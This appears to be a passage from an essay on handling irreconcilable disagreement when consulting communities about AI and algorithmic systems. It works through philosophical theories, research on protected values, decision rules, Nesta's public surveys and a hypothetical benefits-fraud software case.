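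Distrust is easy to mistake for a factual dispute. If a hunter says that the rangers will keep the pictures for years regardless of the rules, more information from the same organisation won't help, because he doesn't trust it. The old hunter who thinks outsiders have no right to end the hunt is a harder case. The team could ask whether he would accept cameras that the village owned and controlled. If he would, his objection is mainly about who is in charge. If he wouldn't, he probably objects to anyone policing the hunt.

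Sorting objections this way takes judgement, and careful readers will disagree. The two human readers in Singh's thesis agreed on 18 values, conflicts or points of agreement in five parliamentary debates, but disagreed on another 34. A team should have two people classify each objection separately, then ask the objector whether the classifications are right.

Bondi and colleagues mention that a community may have no interest in the proposed system. In that case there is no objection to settle, and a team that treats the indifference as a conflict will look for a compromise nobody asked for.

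### Reasonable disagreement and overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that people who think freely will keep disagreeing about religion, morality and how to live, even if they are all reasonable. He called the reasons for this the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people's experiences affect how they weigh the same considerations. A society also can't make room for every value. Someone who still objects after a good discussion is therefore not necessarily ignorant or selfish.

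Rawls then asked how such people could live under common rules. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only because it can't win. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other on those terms, and either side might have stopped if it had become strong enough. The test is whether people would still support the arrangement if they gained power.

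The same test works in the elephant district. Hunters and farmers might both support a ban on filming homes, the hunters because they believe in being left alone and the farmers because of their religious ideas about family life. That agreement would probably last. If hunters accept the cameras only because they expect to lose the vote, they have agreed to a truce, and a team that reports it as consensus will be unprepared if someone breaks the cameras.

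Bondi and colleagues recommend deliberation as a way to uncover overlapping consensus, which they describe as a core set of decisions that everyone can reasonably agree with. This is broader than Rawls's use of the term, which concerned a society's basic institutions. He did not claim that people would agree on particular projects. People may therefore agree on how to decide about the cameras, for instance that hunters must have a say, without agreeing on whether to install them.

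### Values with no common scale

Some philosophers think certain values can't be ranked against each other. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a villager can't decide whether the district would be better off with a clinic or with an untouched forest. If the two were equally good, adding one more nurse to the clinic should make it the better option, so if she still can't choose, they were not equally good.

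Other philosophers describe such cases differently. Ruth Chang argues that the options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. John Broome suggests that "better than" is vague, like "bald". Both would add that people can often compare things without a common unit. For example, people can see that storing footage for one extra day is a small loss of privacy compared with the benefit of saving a village's whole harvest, without converting privacy into kilograms of maize.

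A team can't tell whether a conflict can be settled just by asking whether the values involved share a common scale. Two villagers who both find it impossible to rank a clinic and a forest may still agree to toss a coin. Two brothers who measure everything in money may never agree on how to divide an inheritance.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) uses Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability, which applies when comparing two values undermines one of them. For example, someone who puts a price on a friendship shows that he isn't much of a friend. A hunter who names the sum for which he would let outsiders police the forest may feel that he has already betrayed his family, so asking him for a figure is not a neutral way to measure what he values.

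### Agreeing about the dispute

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), argue that people can agree about a dispute without agreeing on the answer. They call this meta-consensus and describe three forms. People may recognise each other's values as legitimate, accept each other's factual beliefs as credible, or agree on which options are open and how those options relate. The third form includes the common ordering of options that List and colleagues measured in deliberative polls.

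In the elephant case, hunters and farmers might agree that livelihoods and tradition both matter, that nobody yet knows whether the herd is growing, and that the realistic choices are cameras, fences or payments. If they still disagreed about the cameras, the team would know that the cause was not a misunderstanding, and it could describe the remaining dispute in terms that both groups accept. One way to check for misunderstanding is to have each group restate the other's position until the other group says the description is accurate.

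The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is more suspicious of agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus leaves something out, that someone with power decided what to leave out, and that calling the result rational hides that decision. She would rather turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for incompatible positions but accept each other's right to do so. She expects a conflict that has no outlet in ordinary politics to return in a more destructive form.

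Mouffe's argument applies even to an agreed description of the dispute. If everyone accepts that the question is how to reduce "poaching", they have already treated the hunting as illegitimate. She offers little help to a team that has to decide about the cameras by a deadline. She also limits her argument to adversaries who share a commitment to liberty and equality, although they may disagree about what those mean. Her work gives a team a good reason to publish an objection in full instead of editing it until everyone can sign, though it doesn't establish that every objection should prevail.

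### Measuring a refusal to trade

A protected value is one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of another good. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that such values are absolute rules about actions rather than judgements about results. If so, we would expect people who hold them to care less about how much harm an action does, care more about their own part in it, and feel morally obliged to follow the rule.

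Lim and Baron tested these predictions in 1996 by surveying students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as logging untouched forest and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students chose one of three answers: they did not oppose it, it should not be allowed unless the benefits were great enough, or it should not be allowed under any circumstances. Students gave the last answer, which counted as a protected value, 54.5% of the time, with no significant difference between the countries. The researchers had picked actions likely to provoke that answer, so the figure does not estimate how common protected values are in general.

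Students who refused under any circumstances also answered other questions differently from those who opposed an action but would allow it for a large enough benefit:

| Statement | Agreed, among those who might allow the action | Agreed, among those who never would |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
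| People have an obligation to try to stop this, even if they think they don't | 58% | 83% |
| People who say anyone needs to do this are just looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |

The students did not seem to be merely bluffing. Those who refused outright were slightly more willing to say that people may exaggerate their opposition in public, but for 9 of the 20 actions they were less willing.

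An absolute refusal can still depend on where someone lives. Only 9% of the Singaporean students absolutely refused to accept bans on art that some people find offensive, compared with 28% of the Malaysians and 37% of the Americans. Lim and Baron point out that Singapore's government had banned art and publications in the past. People who are used to something may come to accept it even if they once would have refused, or may never think to refuse it.

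Tetlock and colleagues measured how people react when someone else considers a forbidden trade. In one experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. They call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. Other participants read a tragic version, in which the director had one liver and two dying boys. In some descriptions the director decided quickly, and in others he agonised.

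On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at the director averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose Johnny over the money. It rose to 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought, and to 5.71 when he thought for a long time and chose the money. In the tragic version, taking longer made people less angry. Careful consideration, which a design team would probably regard as a sign of respect, can therefore make people angrier if they think the question should never have come up.

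Groups also differ in what they consider taboo. In an earlier experiment with politically active students, proposals to sell things such as votes, organs and adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. A team that sees payment for lost hunting rights as an ordinary offer can't assume that hunters will too.

### How often refusals soften

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people's refusals would hold when challenged. An interviewer asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. On average, students rejected 57% of them whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each action acceptable. They could often think of one, but they changed only 10% of their refusals.

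Later experiments used online questionnaires. In one, absolute refusals went from 57% to 54%, which was not a statistically significant change. In another, participants wrote down a benefit that might justify the action, and refusals on those items fell from 48% to 34%. The effect did not carry over to items for which the same people had not been asked to think of a benefit, where refusals stayed at 46% to 47%.

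In the second of these experiments, some participants also named an exception but still refused. Participants reconsidered 51 refusals and softened 17. In 16 cases, the person described a benefit or circumstance that could justify the action but kept the absolute answer, and in the other 18 the person offered no exception.

Lowering the risk also made a difference. Participants considered whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as killing people or wiping out wild species. Some said they could accept a given harm only if there was no chance of it, or not even then. Yet they approved the wheat in 43% of such cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

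Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" and suggest that challenging them could help in negotiations, but their evidence supports a more limited conclusion. Most participants were students with nothing at stake, and the interviewer had told them that some of their answers might not really be protected values, which hinted that they should reconsider. The researchers also challenged refusals much more than willingness to trade, so they had little chance of finding that people harden their views when pressed from the other side.

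More importantly, participants in these experiments could imagine benefits as large as they liked. Someone who would allow logging for a cure for malaria has admitted an exception to her rule, but she hasn't agreed to logging for a car park. A team that wants to know whether an objection is final should ask about benefits its own system could plausibly bring, because a person's willingness to compromise for an imaginary benefit is little evidence of how they would respond to the real proposal.

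Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. But Tanner and Medin (2004) found in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* that changing the description had no effect on people with strong protected values, though it easily swayed people with few such values. Some absolute refusals are evidently much firmer than others, and hearing someone say "never" isn't enough to tell which.

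The research closest to a design team's work asked people why they objected and then tried to address their reasons. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a survey in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoptions. Their main objections were that rich people would get the organs and babies, that poor people would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a generous minimum income, and that every other method had failed. About 60% still objected, so the stated reasons fully explained the opposition of some people but not of most.

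### From 40 objectors to 18

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that picks out applications for closer checks. It consults 100 people, 25 of whom are applying for benefits, and 40 of the 100 oppose the system. The agency then deals with the objections one at a time:

| Step | People who change their minds | Still opposed | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency shares the facts | 10 | 30 | The facts being correct |
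| It redesigns the system | 8 | 22 | The agency building the new version |
| It guarantees an appeal | 4 | 18 | The appeal remaining available |

More than half of the original opposition can be resolved, but 18 of the 100 participants still object. Fifteen of them are applicants, which is 60% of the 25 applicants, compared with 3 of the other 75 people, or 4%. A report that 82% of participants do not object would be true but would omit this difference.

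Most of the participants who still object to the software are applicants, the people it would check. Chance is a very poor explanation for this. If the 18 objections were spread at random among the 100 participants, the probability that 15 or more would come from applicants would be less than 1 in 100 million.

The agency can also work out from the figures roughly whose minds it changed, even without a record of who objected at the start. If nobody switched from support to opposition, between 15 and 25 of the 25 applicants objected originally. If all 25 did, 10 of them (40%) changed their minds, as did 12 of the 15 other objectors (80%). If only 15 did, none of them changed their minds, but 22 of the 25 other objectors (88%) did. Anywhere in this range, most of the people satisfied by the facts, the redesign and the appeal were not applicants and would never need the appeal.

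The pattern doesn't show why the applicants object. They may fear losing money while a check delays their payment. They may think the state degrades people in need by treating them as suspects, whatever the error rate, in which case their objection rests on a protected value. Or they may not believe that the agency will honour the appeal. The agency could tell these explanations apart by asking each of the 15 whether they would accept the system if payments continued during checks, or if an independent body ran it. It could also propose a different purpose for the software, such as finding people who are entitled to more than they claimed. Until it asks, it can't be sure that the 18 objections are irreconcilable.

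The sample of applicants is also small. Even if the agency picked the 25 at random, the true share who object could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 80%. The agency can be confident that applicants are far more likely to object than other people, but not that most applicants object. If a stop condition depends on a majority, the agency needs to ask more applicants.

Acceptance needs as much scrutiny as opposition. Twelve people changed their minds because of a redesign or an appeal, so if the agency later drops both to save money, opposition could return to 30. Nobody tested the views of the 60 people who supported the system from the start. Some of them might change their minds if they heard about the false fraud alerts from Michigan's MiDAS, but the agency won't find that out if it examines only the objections.

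### Calling a conflict final too early

A team can give up on people it could have satisfied. If the agency had stopped after the first vote, it would have counted 40 irreconcilable objectors when at least 22 were open to facts or changes. Developers may find this mistake convenient, because once they label critics as ideological, they can outvote them without answering their objections. Opponents may also call a conflict irreconcilable to block a system that most of them would accept in another form.

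Each side can easily misjudge the other's motives. In Lim and Baron's survey, people with protected values were more likely to think that anyone who defended the action was acting out of self-interest. A hunter who thinks the conservationists are self-interested has little reason to ask what they might concede, and they may think the same of him.

People may also sound less flexible in public than they are. *Tetlock and Taboo* describes research on politicians who explained their position on abortion. The more fully they acknowledged the arguments on both sides, the less their own supporters trusted them, and their opponents gave them no credit for it. A hunter on a panel who says he might accept cameras under certain conditions takes a similar risk. The team should ask about conditions privately before concluding there are none.

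When a team declares a conflict irreconcilable too early, its record of the conflict is usually thin. The record lists positions, such as "opposed to cameras", but not people's reasons in their own words. It covers only one round of questions and one design. Nobody asked the objectors to describe the system, name a fact that would matter to them or say what they would change. The team's summary may mention a "fundamental difference in values" even though no participant said anything like that.

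### Wearing objectors down

More rounds of discussion reduce the risk of giving up too early but increase the risk that objectors fall silent because they are tired. The practitioner in Groves and colleagues' interviews who was told to go back and get a different answer was describing this kind of pressure. A team that keeps asking will eventually hear less opposition and may sincerely believe it has persuaded people.

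Dropout can produce the same result without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine of the 15 applicants who still object stop coming to the agency's meetings. Opposition falls from 18% of the whole group to about 10% of the 91 people who remain. Among applicants, it falls from 60% to 37.5% (6 of 16). A stop condition that required a majority of applicants to object would no longer be met, although the same 15 people still reject the system. The agency should keep counting the last answer of everyone who leaves, and try to find out why they left.

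Resignation is harder to detect because the person stays and says yes. The agency could offer a choice between "I want this system", "I accept it on these conditions" and "I still oppose it but expect it to go ahead", and should count the last answer as a refusal. A secret ballot a few weeks after the final meeting would also help, since people who agreed only to end the discussion could withdraw their agreement without explaining themselves in front of the others.

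When opposition falls for good reasons, the record shows people changing their answers after a new fact, a new design or an enforceable promise, and they can say which one mattered. When a team has worn people down, opposition falls between rounds even though the team has offered nothing new. The objectors' reasons get shorter or turn into remarks such as "you'll do it anyway", and the people who have stopped objecting are often those who had to take unpaid time off to attend. Some changes are only noise, as in the kidney studies, but noise should affect supporters as well as objectors, so if all the changes go the organisation's way, something else is responsible.

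To guard against both errors, the team can agree on the number of rounds before it starts and hold another only if it has something new to offer. It should ask supporters and objectors the same questions each time. Whenever someone changes their mind, the team should record their earlier answer, their new one, what happened in between, and the reason in their own words, then let them correct the entry.

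## When disagreement is a reason to stop

Of the 100 people the benefits agency consulted, 18 still object to its software, including 15 of the 25 applicants whose claims the software would check. If the agency has asked its follow-up questions and none of the 18 will accept any version it could build, the disagreement appears irreconcilable. That does not settle whether the agency should drop the software.

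### The missing premise

Disagreement alone can't settle whether to build the system, because people who want it may object just as firmly to dropping it. If lasting disagreement were enough to rule out an option, it would rule out both building the system and not building it. The agency needs a further reason to treat the two options differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out the principle that every member of the public must have sufficient reason to endorse a coercive law, though their reasons may differ. Many of its supporters add a presumption in favour of liberty. In the philosopher Stanley Benn's words, "the burden of justification falls on the interferer, not on the person interfered with." Applied to an agency's software, these ideas mean that the agency may not use it on an applicant unless it can justify the software to her, whereas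 leaving her alone needs no justification.

This premise covers only coercion or something close to it. An applicant can't avoid the check without giving up money she needs. Someone who dislikes an optional translation tool on the agency's website can ignore it, so her dislike is a much weaker reason to withdraw it.

Bondi and colleagues hold that a project is for social good only if it responds to the community's values. On that view, the agency couldn't call its software socially good if the software didn't respond to those values. It wouldn't follow that the agency must not use the software, since public bodies do many things, such as collecting debts, that nobody describes as projects for social good.

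An objection can matter because it is evidence of a harm, or because the objector's consent is necessary. When 15 of 25 applicants object, the agency has good evidence that it has overlooked something, and it should investigate. Under some of the rules below, an objection is only a reason to investigate, while under others a refusal is enough to stop deployment.

### Majorities and supermajorities

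One argument for majority rule is that, over many decisions, it gives people what they want more often than other rules do. Suppose three people vote on a series of proposals, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose each proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each person loses only when both others disagree with her, so she gets her way 75% of the time. If proposals needed unanimous support, she would always get her way when she opposed one but only 25% of the time when she favoured one, an average of 62.5%.

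Douglas Rae developed this argument in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* points out that it assumes people don't know how often they will be in the minority and have no special preference for the status quo. But the applicants know they can expect to lose most votes about benefit checks, because they are 15 times as likely to object as everyone else. Majority rule would let the agency continue, even if only the 60 people who supported the software from the start were counted as in favor.

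A supermajority rule requires more support than a simple majority, such as two-thirds or 90%. In James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's classic argument for such a rule, the closer it comes to unanimity, the less likely others are to impose costs on you without your consent. But bargaining also becomes slower and more expensive, so they recommended the rule with the lowest total of both costs. They thought it would be close to majority rule, but not necessarily the same.

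With 82 of 100 people not objecting, the software passes a threshold of two-thirds, three-quarters or 80%, but fails one of 90%. It could also fail the two-thirds threshold if the agency requires active support, because 22 of the 82 stopped objecting only after hearing the facts or winning changes. If those 22 merely tolerate the software, only 60% support it.

The result also depends on whom the agency invited. Applicants were a quarter of the people it consulted, but they might be 2% of the country's adults. If the same share of each group objected nationally, about 5% of adults would oppose the software, so it would meet a 90% threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for how much people stand to lose. Any 11 people in 100 could block a proposal that needs 90% support, whether they feared losing their rent money or disliked the software's name.

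According to *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the limits that countries place on majorities include supermajority rules, constitutional protection of civil liberties, and protected status for certain minorities. The last two are more useful to the applicants because they depend on who would suffer and how.

### A veto for those who bear the harm

A veto would let the applicants stop the software no matter how many other people wanted it. The applicants know best what a delayed payment does to them, and a majority that will never face a check can't consent to one for them. The veto could belong to each applicant or to the applicants as a group.

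If each applicant had a veto, one objector would be enough to stop deployment. Boettcher describes a similar version of public justification, in which a reason that only one qualified citizen recognises may be enough to defeat a law. He rejects the strong presumption against state coercion behind this version. Critics also argue that hardly any law could survive so many vetoes, which philosophers call the "empty set" objection.

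Gerald Gaus answers the empty set objection by arguing that most people rank some imperfect rule above having no rule. An applicant who dislikes every method of checking claims may still prefer one of them to no checks, if only because the public might stop funding benefits if nobody checked claims. This helps to justify checking in general, but not the software, because the agency already checks claims by hand, so rejecting the software doesn't mean choosing no checks.

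Philosophers also discount some refusals. Gaus observes that people may withhold assent from "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion". Most theorists therefore ask what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned well. Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that it is patronising to coerce someone based on what an idealised version of her would think. This objection is serious here because the agency that wants the software would be the one imagining what better-informed applicants would accept.

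A group veto avoids some of these problems. The 15 applicants who objected, out of 25, could stop the software if the veto required a simple majority, but not if it required two-thirds, which would be 17. The agency would need votes from many more applicants before relying on either result. It should also define the group beforehand, because the three other objectors might include a caseworker who would have to explain the software's mistakes and could reasonably argue that she bears some of the harm too.

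### A floor that no majority may lower

Another approach is to list basic entitlements and forbid any system that takes them away. Bondi and colleagues would use this approach to protect the people living beside the polluting factory.

A floor protects one person as much as it protects many. Suppose the agency suspends payments during a check, and some applicants then can't buy food. If the floor includes having enough to eat, the agency can't use the software in that form, even if only one applicant objects or nobody does. If payments continue during checks, the floor probably allows the software, although 15 applicants still oppose it.

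The main difficulty is agreeing on what belongs on the list. A short list may leave out what the applicants care about most, such as not being treated as suspects, while a long one may rule out almost every system, including the present one. The entitlements can also conflict. Bondi and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, which might protect residents from armed robbery but expose vulnerable groups to more unequal treatment by the police. Security and fair treatment both look like basic entitlements, and the list doesn't rank them.

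### What people could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test based on reasons instead of votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The test is whether people *could* reasonably reject a principle, not whether they do. An applicant who would lose her home therefore has grounds to reject the software even if she never heard about the consultation, while someone who objects out of spite does not have grounds to reject it.

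To apply the test, the agency compares the burdens on individuals one at a time. Suppose the software would save £2 million a year in a country with 40 million adults, or 5 pence per adult. An applicant whose payment stops for six weeks during a check could miss her rent. The agency can't add up 40 million savings of 5 pence to outweigh her loss, because no single taxpayer has a complaint nearly as strong as hers. If the agency could keep paying people during checks for a few more pence per taxpayer, she could reasonably reject the version that stops payments.

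An applicant's objection to the software fails if every alternative would place a heavier burden on someone else. Without the software, for example, caseworkers might be so busy with pointless manual checks that other applicants wait ten weeks for their first payment. Those applicants would have a stronger complaint than hers, so her objection would not be a reason to stop deployment unless the agency could find a third option.

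People can also object to how a system selects them. Scanlon's followers contrast a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. People can object that the first fails to respect those it burdens, an objection that doesn't apply to the second. Similarly, an applicant might accept a random check but reject one triggered by her postcode, even if both took the same time.

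Comparing people one at a time causes trouble when many people face a serious burden. In a well-known example, a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so this method seems to support tossing a coin. Some contractualists reply that a coin toss would treat four of the five as if they weren't there. Derek Parfit's cases are harder to answer. If one person would suffer agony for a hundred years, and a million others for a hundred years minus a day, comparing them individually favours the one, which many people find hard to believe.

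The other problem is that somebody has to judge what is reasonable. Thomas Nagel suggests that when the interests of rich and poor people are far enough apart, somebody may have reasonable grounds to reject whatever principle is proposed. The test is most useful to the agency for structuring the argument, because it requires the agency to describe the worst-off person under each option, which counting votes does not.

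### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent is a standard for decisions that affect Indigenous peoples. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation, "prior" means before anyone approves the project, and "informed" means people understand what the project would do. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without such consent. It also requires a state to consult them through their own institutions, in order to obtain their consent, before approving a project that affects their lands.

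Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples a veto. Under the declaration, states are to consult them "in order to obtain" their consent, which could mean that a state must get consent or only that it must sincerely try. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that large projects with a major impact on the territory of the Saramaka, a tribal people, required their consent as well as consultation.

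The best argument for the standard is that these peoples have a right to govern themselves, which colonial states overrode. Consent is therefore collective, and each people decides how to give it. This is also the standard's main weakness, because a government can negotiate with whichever leaders are most willing to agree, and a people's own institutions may exclude some members.

Benefit applicants are not a people and have no governing institutions, so the standard doesn't apply to them directly. If the agency applied it anyway, it would have to conclude that it lacked consent, because most of the applicants it asked said no. But using the standard's name for this is risky, because organisations could start to treat a right of self-government as another form of stakeholder consultation. The standard might apply in full in the elephant case. If the hunters are an Indigenous people and the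 cameras would stand on their land, it doesn't matter that they make up only 3% of the district.

### Which rules would stop the software

| Rule | Result for the agency | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support | Continue | Very little, with at least 60 supporters |
| Supermajority | Continue at 80%, stop at 90% | The threshold, the mix of people consulted and whether tolerating the software counts as support |
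| Veto for each applicant | Stop | Every applicant dropping their objection |
| Veto for applicants as a group | Stop by simple majority, continue if it takes two-thirds | A ballot of more applicants |
| Floor of basic entitlements | Stop if checks leave people without essentials | Paying people during checks |
| Reasonable rejection | Stop if an alternative would burden everyone less than the software burdens the worst-off applicant | Heavier burdens under every alternative |
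| Free, prior and informed consent | Does not apply directly; by analogy, stop | The applicants agreeing through a body of their own |

A floor combined with a group veto seems the most defensible choice for a system that people can't avoid. The floor protects an applicant whom the other applicants would outvote, and the veto covers harms nobody thought to list. The agency would still have to defend how it defines the group and what share of votes a veto requires. Majority support is a better rule for systems that burden everyone about equally.

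### What the British public thinks should decide

Nesta, a UK research and innovation foundation, commissioned a survey of 2,050 UK adults in November 2025. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 46% thought public support should matter more than financial considerations in evaluating AI tools for public services, and 18% thought the opposite. Asked who should decide, 52% leaned towards requiring a public consultation and 20% towards leaving it to experts.

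These answers are a good reason not to treat savings as decisive. But they don't help the agency choose between the rules, because the reported questions don't cover what should happen when the general public supports a tool and the people most affected reject it. The agency also needs to define "public support". Support for AI was highest in health care, at 38%, with 31% opposed, so a strict majority rule would have kept AI out of every service in the survey.

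Although there is a case for consulting people before development, many people in the survey wanted the consultation later: 27% during testing and 28% after a trial but before the full rollout. By either point, an organisation has already built or bought the tool.

Nesta has published two figures from the survey for the share of people who trust public bodies to use AI responsibly. Its article for managers gives 23%, while a press release gives 40%. Horton (2025) repeated the higher figure in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*. Nesta doesn't explain the difference, so neither figure is safe to rely on.

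### Judging whether the public is ready for a tool

Nesta has also developed a way to ask people about particular tools, described in *The AI Social Readiness process*. An independent expert first assesses the tool against a standard list of risks. Nesta turns the findings into short videos. Small groups watch them, discuss the tool for about three and a half hours and answer questions individually. Nesta then publishes a label with the ratings, the main concerns and its recommendations.

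It tried this on two tools in 2025. Consult, which a UK government team developed, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Magic Notes, from the company Beam, transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. The results come from Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* and Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*:

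| | Consult (144 people) | Magic Notes (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about its use | 60% | 83% |
| Negative about its use | 18% | 10% |
| Agree or disagree that the benefits outweigh the risks | 45% to 28% | 74% to 11% |
| Comfortable or uncomfortable with the risks | 42% to 34% | 72% to 15% |

The workshop ratings for Magic Notes are a reason to be cautious about using general polls to stop a particular project. Only 29% of survey respondents supported AI in social care, but the gap between the survey and the workshop ratings suggests that people who oppose "AI in social care" may accept a tool that takes notes. The gap doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind, because the workshops involved different people and questions.

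Nesta concluded from both sets of ratings that there was "overall public satisfaction" with the tool, although fewer than half of the Consult participants were comfortable with its risks, so it is hard to tell what rating would have meant "not ready". Nesta presents the label as advice for managers to use alongside technical evaluations, so managers still make the decision.

The share of people who were negative about Consult, 18%, happens to match the share who still object to the benefits software. An average can't show whether those 18% had anything in common. For Magic Notes, Nesta ran separate sessions with 36 people who receive social care. It found that 75% were positive, with no statistically significant difference from the general public. With so few people, support among care users could still be more than 20 points lower, but a split as wide as the one between benefit applicants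 and everyone else would have been obvious.

More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the workshops took place, and several groups said the discussion should have come first. Nesta reports that both developers accepted all the recommendations. Participants evidently influenced how the tools would work, but they did not recommend that either developer withdraw a tool.

### When the present arrangement also harms people

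Stopping a project leaves the existing problem in place. Only 13% of the public participants in the Magic Notes workshops were satisfied with the current social care process. In the benefits case, caseworkers who choose by instinct which claims to check may make more mistakes than the software or unfairly target the same groups. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers, whose judgement can also be biased, after trying its own welfare software. The presumption against interference is also weaker than it first appears, because the agency already interferes with applicants by checking them manually.

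Bondi and colleagues argue that a net improvement is not enough to justify a project, although some supporters would conclude that it is. They object that this standard ignores how gains are distributed, individual liberties and rights, and how circumstances shape what people want.

Those reasons don't prove that the present arrangement is better. The most informative evidence comes from people who live under it. The applicants know what manual checks are like, and 15 of 25 still prefer them to the software. By contrast, most care users in Nesta's workshops were positive about Magic Notes. The argument from the status quo therefore supports Magic Notes much better than it supports the benefits software.

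Supporters of a system may also compare it only with doing nothing. Bondi and colleagues cite Ben Green's criticism that "AI for social good" steers researchers towards small technical improvements and away from larger reforms. A participant in the Magic Notes workshops similarly said that AI "can't be a plaster" for the crisis in social care. The agency could hire more staff or simplify its claim form. If it drops the software, it should say what it will do about the existing delays.

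### When a small group could hold out for gain

Anyone with a veto can try to sell it. Suppose each of the 15 applicants could block the software, which would save £2 million a year. Each could demand nearly all of that money, and the last to agree would have the strongest bargaining position. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of haggling when a decision needs almost everyone's agreement.

A group veto with a secret ballot removes most of the problem, because no single applicant controls the outcome and nobody can prove how she voted. The agency can also rule out payments to individual voters and offer any compensation to everyone the software affects. The group could still bargain, but that isn't necessarily an abuse. If delays would cost applicants £300,000 a year, a payment of £300,000 would only make up their loss. Even a demand for more might be fair, since it isn't obvious why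 the agency should keep all the savings from a system whose risks fall on applicants.

People who hold out for gain want the project to go ahead on better terms. The 15 applicants have rejected every version, so nothing suggests that they are waiting for a higher offer. If the agency suspects otherwise, it can ask what terms they would accept, but it shouldn't assume greed just because their refusal is inconvenient.

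### When the beneficiaries are absent

The people who would gain from a system may not know it, or may not exist yet. An honest person who will apply for benefits next year might get her money sooner because of the software, but she has no reason to attend a meeting about it now. Nesta's separate sessions on Magic Notes were for people already receiving social care. People still waiting for it might gain more from any time social workers save.

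Rules based on consent are especially likely to overlook such people. Theorists of public justification tend to leave future generations out of the public, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Scanlon's test covers only what people owe one another, so protecting the elephants would require a different argument.

The agency can represent absent beneficiaries by recruiting people who expect to apply soon, or by appointing someone to argue for those it can't reach. But it has to do the same for absent people who would lose out, such as future applicants whom the software would wrongly flag. Beneficiaries also tend to have an advocate already, because the organisation proposing a system usually describes its benefits at length.

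The argument from absent beneficiaries also depends on the promised benefits reaching them. Participants in the Magic Notes workshops asked how councils would use the time saved. One, a manager, admitted that their first thought was to give each social worker five extra cases. That might shorten the waiting list, but existing clients would get no more of their social worker's time. The argument is strongest when a system would save lives and people clearly can't get the same help another way, and much weaker when the main benefit is a saving that nobody has promised to spend on them.

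### Options short of stopping

An organisation can often meet an objection without giving up the whole project. The alternatives suit different conflicts:

| Option | Conflicts it can help with | Conflicts it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower use | Objections to particular tasks or harms | Objections to the system's basic purpose |
| An opt-out | Different views about what someone will accept for herself | Harms to people who can't leave, or to third parties |
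| Local variation | Different priorities in different places | A minority that loses everywhere |
| A time-limited trial | Disputed facts and some distrust | A belief that the system is wrong even if it works |

Narrowing the use of Magic Notes was the natural response to some of the doubts about it. Participants were uneasy about recording meetings with victims of abuse, and Nesta advised councils to write guidance for such cases. The benefits agency could use its software only to find people who are entitled to more money. That might satisfy applicants who fear losing payments, but not those who object to any automated profiling. A narrow use can also expand later, so Nesta's reports list changes that would require a new assessment, such as removing human review or letting Magic Notes recommend who should receive care.

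An opt-out is useful only if people can take it without a penalty. If applicants who refuse the software wait an extra month for a manual check, many will give in. The alternative must also avoid whatever they object to. Beam says that when it isn't appropriate to record a meeting, many social workers dictate their notes to Magic Notes afterwards. This helps someone who doesn't want her voice recorded, but an AI system still processes her family's history, which she may also object to. Some systems can't offer a real opt-out. For example, a camera on a forest path has to photograph a hunter before anyone can know that he refused.

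Local variation lets each council or district decide for itself. It would work for a dispute between a farming valley that wants cameras and a hunting valley that doesn't, as long as people and elephants mostly stay where they are. It does little for benefit applicants, who could lose every local vote instead of one national vote if they are a small minority in every district.

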